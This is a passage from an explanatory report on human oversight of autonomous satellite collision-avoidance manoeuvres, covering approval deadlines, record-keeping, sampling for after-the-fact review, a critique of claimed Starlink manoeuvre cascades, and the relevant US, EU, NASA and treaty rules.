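A burn can belong to several classes. A large burn near a crewed craft, based on old data, should meet the requirements of all three classes if there is time. Aerospace America's *Needed* notes that NASA uses collision probability when deciding whether to move the International Space Station. An unannounced burn nearby could therefore invalidate a calculation that the station's controllers were about to act on.

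The size of a burn is only a rough guide to its importance. The space-software company GMV is supporting an ESA study of whether manoeuvre decisions should also account for how a collision would affect nearby satellites. By that standard, an operator might want a person to review a decision not to manoeuvre in a crowded orbital shell, even if the proposed burn was tiny. An essay in The Space Review on weapons in orbit raises the question of whether a machine should have the authority to make a manoeuvre that could trigger an international crisis. A burn towards another country's military satellite could therefore deserve its own class.

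The operator can calculate how late a plan can arrive and still leave time for a person to approve it. In the earlier example, a plan that arrived four hours before closest approach left 13 minutes for review. If a review takes ten minutes, the cut-off is therefore 3 hours and 57 minutes before closest approach. A plan that arrives later falls under the emergency limits.

This creates a loophole, because an operator with too few reviewers would see more cases pass the deadline, and the machine would gain authority simply because nobody had reviewed them. Oktenli's warning about time running out applies here. The emergency limits have to allow larger burns than the routine ones, because a late burn must change the satellite's speed more to shift its position by the same amount. They can be stricter about purpose, permitting only burns that increase the miss distance in the present conjunction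 and create no new conjunction above the threshold. The operator should also keep separate counts of the cases that reached this class because of a queue and those in which the warning was late, as in the Stargaze event.

A veto also needs a deadline. Suppose a Starlink satellite publishes an avoidance burn and the other operator keeps its own satellite on course. If a controller then cancels the burn, neither satellite manoeuvres. The cancellation has to produce a new ephemeris at once, and after a certain point the controller should be able to stop the burn only for a serious reason, such as a thruster fault. Cancelling also means accepting the original risk, so the controller needs to see the collision probability without the burn before cancelling it.

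Before giving software authority over a class of manoeuvres, an operator can run it alongside its staff without letting it command the satellite. GMV is preparing a version of ESA's autonomous avoidance system for these shadow operations, which satellite operators would run in their own control centres. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one plan in 1,000 has a serious fault, an operator would have to check about 3,000 plans and find no serious faults. Starlink produces that many plans in under three days, and checking them at ten minutes each would take 500 staff-hours. ESA would need about 115 years to produce them at its 2021 rate of one manoeuvre every two weeks. It would have to rely on simulated or historical conjunctions, or on other operators' records, but it makes so few manoeuvres that a person can approve each one.

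## Reviewing a fleet's manoeuvres and answering for them

Few operators of large fleets will have a person check every manoeuvre beforehand, so much of the human oversight has to come afterwards. By then it is too late to prevent a collision, but the reviewer has time, knows where both objects actually went, and can compare thousands of decisions.

### What to record

A reviewer should judge a decision by the data the system had at the time. A conjunction data message (CDM) that arrived ten minutes after the burn doesn't count against the system, though somebody should find out why it was late.

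| Record | What a reviewer can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Every CDM and ephemeris the system used, with its time of arrival and the time of the last observation | Whether the data were fresh |
| Software version, probability method, assumed object sizes and threshold | Whether the same inputs produce the same answer again |
| Rejected options, including no burn | Whether a better choice was available |
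| The rule or person that authorised the burn, and which operator had agreed to move | Whether the burn stayed within the approved limits |
| Commands sent, and the thruster's response | Whether the satellite made the burn that had passed screening |
| Tracked orbits of both objects afterwards | Whether the burn worked, and how close the objects would have come without it |

The settings need dates because they change. SpaceX's rule in 2021 did not require a Starlink satellite to manoeuvre for a conjunction with a collision probability of 1 in a million, but its present rule does.

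The method of calculation can also change the collision probability. Budoni, Thorn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Collision Avoidance NorthStar's Solution for Safe and Efficient Satellite Operations*, cite a comparison of 80,453 conjunctions. The usual two-dimensional method gave a very different probability from a three-dimensional one in 5.6% of them, or about 4,500 cases. Their own software first checks whether the simpler method's assumptions hold, then chooses between the two. A reviewer who doesn't know which method the software chose could mistake a legitimate difference for a fault.

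Oktenli wants operators to share a standard statement of who has accepted responsibility for a manoeuvre, for what period, and when the arrangement ends. Such a statement would have settled part of the dispute between OneWeb and SpaceX, which gave different accounts of SpaceX's role.

An operator can test a record by running the stored version of the software on the stored inputs and checking that it produces the same burn. If the burn is different, the record lacks something, such as a setting or a message. For a learned model, the operator also has to keep the trained parameters, because retraining changes the model's outputs even if the rest of the program stays the same.

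Storage is only a minor obstacle to keeping these records. At one megabyte per decision, Starlink's latest half-year of manoeuvres would take up about 207 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Decisions not to move also need records. There are far more of them, but a shorter entry is enough when the collision probability is well below the threshold.

The operator keeps these records itself and might be tempted to alter them after an accident. To show that it hasn't, it can compute a digital fingerprint of each day's records and file it with a regulator. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what the records contain, but altered records would no longer match it.

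### How many manoeuvres to review

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of all manoeuvres, and a reviewer examines *n* of them at random. The chance that at least one of the *n* has the fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 manoeuvre in 100, a random sample of about 300 manoeuvres has a 95% chance of including at least one that was affected. If the fault affects 1 in 1,000, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet makes many more manoeuvres than the sample contains.

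Both numbers hold only if reviewers recognise every faulty case they see. If they recognise only 60%, the samples have to grow to about 500 and 5,000. If nobody on the team suspects that another operator's covariances are too small, no sample is large enough to reveal the problem. The team can measure the recognition rate by planting faults in the samples, as in the tests of reviewers before a burn.

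Even if reviewers found no faults in a sample of 3,000 manoeuvres, Starlink's latest half-year could include about 200 faulty ones. Reviewing a sample of that size is still practical. At half an hour each, 3,000 reviews take 1,500 hours, less than a twentieth of the time needed to approve every manoeuvre at ten minutes each.

The reviewer should take some of the half-year's sample from just after each software update, because that is often when faults first appear. Starlink makes 300 manoeuvres in a little over six hours, so a team could examine 300 from the first day after each update and learn within days whether the new version has a common fault.

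Random sampling works badly for rare faults. Suppose the software always fails in one unusual situation that accounts for 1 manoeuvre in 10,000, or about 21 in the half-year. A random sample of 3,000 manoeuvres has only about a 26% chance of including any of them. A reviewer who searches the records for that situation can examine all 21 in a day or two. Good candidates for targeted review are unusually large burns, burns near crewed craft, cancelled burns, and manoeuvres for which two calculations of the probability disagreed. SpaceX's 22 failures to reduce the risk as intended are few enough to investigate one by one.

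A sample of manoeuvres also leaves out the most dangerous kind of mistake, a wrong decision not to manoeuvre. The operator has to separately sample the conjunctions that led to no manoeuvre, concentrating on those that were just below the threshold, relied on old data, or had the objects pass much closer than predicted.

Some severe faults will not be in the records because the conditions that trigger them have not yet occurred together. For example, a thruster might fail during a solar storm while Space-Track.org is down. The operator can create that combination in a simulator and repeat it with different timings. It should not rely on random trials to produce such rare events. Budoni and colleagues note that estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million random trials. At SpaceX's threshold of 3 in 10 million, the same precision would take more than 300 million.

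### Harm that appears only across the fleet

A reviewer who checks manoeuvres one at a time can approve every one in a sample and still miss a pattern across them. SpaceX's list of the ten objects its satellites avoided most often is a mild example. Four belong to Satellogic, an Earth-observation company, and three to the Chinese operator that SpaceX lists as GUOX / ZJ Lab. Together these seven satellites caused 9,432 manoeuvres in six months. Each manoeuvre may have been correct given the warning, but a standing arrangement with the two operators might have made many of them unnecessary.

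A more serious possibility is that avoidance manoeuvres cause further ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, claim in *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* that this happens in Starlink on a large scale. In their account, a satellite speeds up or slows down to avoid an outside object, which brings it closer to a neighbour in its own fleet. The neighbour moves to restore the gap and so comes closer to the next satellite, which moves in turn.

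#### The model

Chen and colleagues compare this to a traffic jam that forms on a motorway without any obstacle, because each driver brakes slightly harder than the driver in front. In their model, all satellites in an orbital shell follow the same policy. Each one adjusts its speed according to three things: the gap to its nearest neighbour in front, with strength α₁; its own speed, with strength α₂; and the neighbour's speed, with strength α₃. For small disturbances, each satellite's change of speed is then *H* times that of the satellite in front, where

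*H* = (α₁ + α₃λ) / (α₁ + α₂λ + λ²)

and λ describes how the disturbance changes over time. If the size of *H* is below 1, the disturbance shrinks from one satellite to the next. If it is above 1, the disturbance grows. With growth of 10% per step, the 22nd step is about eight times as large as the original disturbance, and with shrinkage of 10% per step it is about a tenth.

The disturbance dies out in a fleet of any size only if

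α₂² − α₃² ≥ 2α₁

A fleet that reacts strongly to gaps and weakly to speeds violates this condition. Chen and colleagues estimated the three reaction strengths from Starlink's published paths and found that the fleet consistently violated the condition. They conclude that a chain ends only when the satellites have changed altitude enough to pass each other safely.

A fleet could avoid these knock-on manoeuvres by having each satellite react less strongly, but the gaps between satellites would then shrink during a disturbance, so the fleet would need wider spacing and hold fewer satellites. Chen and colleagues propose that each satellite respond to the neighbour behind it as well as the one in front. Two satellites would then share each disturbance, which would fade in both directions. In a replay of Starlink's data, this cut the number of extra manoeuvres per external avoidance by about 80%.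 A replay can't show how a real fleet would behave, but the proposal needs no new hardware.

#### The evidence

The team had an unusually large set of data:

| Data | Records | Objects | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink ephemerides, one position a minute | 14.4 billion | 5,309 | December 2022 to January 2024 |
| Public orbit data for satellites and debris | 55 million | 24,237 | May 2019 to January 2024 |
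| Conjunction reports from the website CelesTrak | 17 million | 24,435 | December 2019 to January 2024 |

They first looked for a Starlink satellite that had a conjunction with an outside object, with a collision probability of at least 1 in 100,000, and whose average orbital radius then differed from the prediction by at least 1 km. Next they checked whether the satellite had moved closer to a neighbour, and whether that neighbour later slowed down and widened the gap. If so, they counted the neighbour's burn as part of a chain and repeated the search from there.

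The main example begins in June 2023, when TROPICS-07, a small NASA weather satellite, approached Starlink-2068 at an altitude of about 550 km. The collision probability was about 1.6 in 100,000, just above SpaceX's threshold at the time. Starlink-2068 moved, which brought it closer to Starlink-2418, and the chain continued for 22 steps. In another example, a single fragment of Cosmos 1408, the satellite that Russia destroyed in a 2021 weapons test, led to 27 further manoeuvres. The often-quoted figure of 41 extra manoeuvres per external avoidance is the maximum over the whole period, and the minimum was 1.

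Chen and colleagues attribute 81.4% of manoeuvres between Starlink satellites to such chains. Elsewhere, they apply the same percentage to all of Starlink's manoeuvres, a much larger claim. They also calculate that the chains waste 79.5% of the fleet's lifetime, assuming each satellite has fuel for 350 avoidance manoeuvres. SpaceX now reports 46 manoeuvres a year for its Gen 2 satellites. At that rate, the fuel would last more than seven years, longer than the roughly five years SpaceX usually plans to operate a satellite, so running out of fuel does not seem to be the main danger.

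There are good reasons to doubt that all of these chains are real, starting with the size of the burn that begins them. Changing the average radius of an orbit at 550 km by 1 km takes a velocity change of about 55 cm per second, roughly 50 times that of ESA's typical avoidance burn. SpaceX doesn't publish the size of its burns, but a search for orbital changes that large probably misses most small avoidance manoeuvres and may pick up satellites that were changing altitude for other reasons.

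The way the search extends a chain is also open to doubt. In 2023, Starlink satellites often made routine corrections every day, so a neighbour might well have slowed down soon afterwards by coincidence. If that happened in 80% of cases, about 1 search in 135 would find a chain of at least 22 steps without a real chain reaction. The team could have measured this effect by starting the same search from satellites that had not avoided anything, but they describe no such comparison.

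The model is also a loose fit, because its satellites respond smoothly to any change in the gap, whereas SpaceX describes a probability threshold below which a satellite does not respond. A shift of a few hundred metres may leave the probability of meeting a neighbour far below that threshold. The team's strongest point is that internal manoeuvres kept increasing in the second half of 2023, when the number of first-generation satellites hardly changed. But the evidence for that increase depends on the team's own method of identifying manoeuvres.

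#### What SpaceX's figures can settle

SpaceX's half-yearly reports can't be used to test the claim because they don't show how many manoeuvres Starlink satellites made to avoid each other. The list of the ten most-avoided objects contains no Starlink satellites, but this isn't evidence against chain reactions, because an object had to cause more than 1,000 manoeuvres to get on the list. Even if every manoeuvre not accounted for by the list had been made to avoid another Starlink satellite, the average would have been only about 20 per satellite. The list is therefore compatible with almost any share of such manoeuvres, from none to more than 90%.

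SpaceX attributes none of its 22 failures to a neighbour's manoeuvre. This suggests that chains of avoidance manoeuvres, if they occur, rarely leave a satellite at risk, though they could still waste fuel and make the fleet harder to predict. To show whether chains occur, SpaceX would have to publish how many manoeuvres its satellites made to avoid each other, and how many of those followed a recent avoidance burn by the other satellite.

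A chain could also run between two fleets, although Oktenli notes that a cascade is not inevitable. In that case, neither operator would have all the records, so only a joint review could find the chain.

### Who has to answer to whom

Governments have mostly asked operators to disclose information. None of the rules below clearly requires a person to approve each manoeuvre.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Human approval of each manoeuvre | Disclosure |
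|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's FCC licences | SpaceX | No | Half-yearly reports |
| The FCC's new Part 100 | Operators under FCC rules | None announced | Sharing of orbital data |
| NASA's NPR 8079.1 | NASA's own missions | No, but usually a way to halt manoeuvres | Notice to NASA's analysts |
| EU Space Act, as proposed | Operators that serve the EU | No | Sharing of orbital data and planned manoeuvres |
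| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems, probably not today's threshold rules | No, but people must be able to intervene | Information for the people in charge |
| UN sustainability guidelines | Nobody is bound | No | Recommended |
| 1972 Liability Convention | States | No | No |

#### The FCC

SpaceX files its reports under what it calls voluntary commitments, but it can't simply drop them because the FCC wrote them into its orders of April 2021 for the Gen 1 fleet and December 2022 for Gen 2. The FCC asks about conjunctions, manoeuvres, difficulties in avoiding collisions, failed satellites and outages of the avoidance system. It counts even a single satellite's failure to reach its intended level of risk as an outage, which is why the 22 failures are public.

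The FCC asks SpaceX how many conjunctions it identified and how many led to action. SpaceX's July 2026 report gives the number of manoeuvres but not the number of conjunctions, so an outsider can't work out how often the system identified a conjunction without moving the satellite. Nobody can reconstruct a particular decision from totals, either.

On 22 July 2026, three weeks after SpaceX filed its report, the FCC adopted new licensing rules. These move satellite licensing from Part 25 of the FCC's rules to a new Part 100, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). The FCC's summary (2026) lists a requirement for satellite operators to share space situational awareness data, which covers where objects are and where they are going. Canadian operators who want to serve the US market will face data-sharing duties too, according to SpaceQ's *FCC overhauls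 orbital licensing with new Part 100 framework* (2026). The FCC is also asking for comments on further changes.

This would help with missing ephemerides, one of SpaceX's main complaints. But an operator could publish excellent ephemerides without reporting how well its avoidance system performs, including how often its satellites failed to avoid a risk. SpaceX also wants the FCC or another regulator to check the quality of ephemerides, and without such checks an operator could comply by uploading poor ones.

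#### TraCSS

The US government is also changing who issues the warnings. The White House's Space Policy Directive-3 (2018) made the Department of Commerce responsible for civil space traffic services. The Office of Space Commerce's *Let's Talk Space Traffic Coordination* (2024) describes the resulting Traffic Coordination System for Space, or TraCSS, as an open data repository that provides basic warnings. The plan in the office's *TraCSS Update* (2024) is for the system to combine the military catalogue with operators' ephemerides and compare all objects with each other about every four hours, twice as often as the military screening.

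In 2025 the administration proposed to cancel TraCSS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Adjusts as Commerce Cuts Space Traffic Management Program* reported that even companies that hoped to compete with it objected. According to SatNews (2026), an executive order of 18 December 2025 began to phase out the military's free service for commercial operators and replace it with a civil service that charges fees. Oktenli reports that by August 2026 TraCSS had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites. Only about 5,000 working satellites belong to operators other than SpaceX, so this figure must include much of the Starlink fleet.

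TraCSS gives operators information and leaves the decision to them. Oktenli wants it to stay that way and warns against turning a shared alert into a universal manoeuvre policy. He proposes message formats that distinguish an observation from an estimate, and an estimate from a non-binding recommendation. A civil service could also keep an independent copy of every warning and ephemeris it handles, so that a reviewer could check part of an operator's record against a source the operator does not control. Fees could weaken this check if they led small operators to leave the service.

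#### NASA's own missions

NASA has the most specific rules for autonomous manoeuvres. In NPR 8079.1, its procedural requirements for avoiding collisions, NASA (2023) tells managers of such missions to follow a process that they have agreed with the agency's collision analysts. The process typically includes four things:

- an emulator, meaning software that predicts what the autonomous system will do well enough to produce ephemerides with covariances;
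- prompt reports of any anomaly that affects the satellite's ability to avoid a collision;
- a way to halt planned manoeuvres for safety reasons;
- notice to the analysts of every manoeuvre the satellite starts by itself.

The emulator is the most interesting of the four because it would let analysts ask how a satellite would respond to a plan that nobody has carried out yet. OneWeb needed this ability before it moved its satellite in 2021. The emulator could also replay old decisions in a later review.

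The provisions on autonomous manoeuvres contain no mandatory requirements, which NASA marks with the word "shall". A mission's obligations depend on its agreement with the analysts. Under the document, the project manager decides whether to make an avoidance manoeuvre. For an autonomous satellite, the manager presumably makes that decision in advance by approving the process, and the power to halt a manoeuvre keeps a person on the loop. The rules apply to NASA's missions and don't bind commercial operators such as SpaceX.

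#### The European Union and the United Nations

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. It would cover European operators and foreign ones that provide services in the EU, and most of its duties would start in 2030. Operators would have to use a collision-avoidance service and share their orbital data and planned manoeuvres with it, but a person would not have to approve each burn. The final law may differ.

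Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. This is close to having a human on the loop. The article requires people to confirm individual results only for certain biometric identification systems, and normally two people must do so.

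The EU AI Act probably doesn't cover most collision avoidance today. It does not treat software as AI if the software only carries out rules that people have written, so a fixed threshold on collision probability falls outside it. A learned go/no-go model could count as AI, but it would also have to be high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of road traffic, energy supply and critical digital infrastructure, but not space traffic. A lawyer could plausibly argue that a satellite internet network is critical digital infrastructure and that its avoidance system is a safety component, but that reading is untested. The duties for high-risk systems also don't apply yet.

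The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities in 2019. The guidelines encourage states to keep contact details up to date, share orbital data and check for conjunctions throughout a controlled flight. Working contact details might have prevented part of the 2021 dispute over the Chinese space station. But the guidelines are voluntary and don't require human approval of manoeuvres.

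#### Fault after a collision

Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, each state is responsible for its national space activities, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. The United States therefore answers to other states for SpaceX's activities in space. The treaty lets each state decide whether a person must supervise each manoeuvre.

The 1972 Liability Convention determines who pays for damage. A state that launches a satellite, pays for its launch or provides the launch site is a "launching state". If the satellite damages something on the ground or an aircraft in flight, the launching state is liable even if nobody made a mistake. If it damages another state's satellite in orbit, the launching state is liable only if the damage was its own fault or that of persons it is responsible for.

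The Convention doesn't define fault, and states have rarely tested what the term means. The best-known claim, Canada's over the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, concerned radioactive debris that fell on Canadian territory in 1978. Neither the United States nor Russia is known to have brought a claim over the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251.

If an automated satellite manoeuvred into the path of a foreign one and destroyed it, the claimant would look for a mistake by a person. An engineer might have released the software without enough testing, a manager might have ignored earlier failures, or the operator might have promised to keep the satellite on its path. Breaking an agreement or a widely used standard would be good evidence of fault, though not conclusive. The defence might answer that the claimant never published an ephemeris. Human approval of the manoeuvre wouldn't settle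 whether anyone was at fault, since a careless approval can also be a fault, and so can an approval procedure that is too slow.

If everyone acted reasonably and the software still made a bad decision, the claimant might recover nothing, because the Convention refers to the fault of states and persons. Levchenko (2026), in *Risk-Based Model for the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Space Activities*, notes that the space treaties do not explicitly regulate AI and considers them inadequate for dividing responsibility among several parties when a system's decisions are opaque. She proposes requirements, including independent verification, that grow stricter with the system's autonomy, the possible harm and the difficulty of human intervention. She also discusses a proposal to prohibit harmful outcomes, such as creating debris, and leave the choice of technology open.

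Ginn (2024) argues in *Establishing Order in Orbit* that AI can help states comply with space law by detecting, tracking and reacting to hazards. On that view, an operator that insisted on manual approval and reacted too late could be at fault.

A claim under the Convention goes from one state to another, so a company has to persuade its government to act. If the governments can't agree, either can ask for a commission to decide, but the decision is binding only if both have agreed to be bound. The claimant has to show why the other satellite moved, or why it didn't, and most of the evidence is in the accused operator's records.
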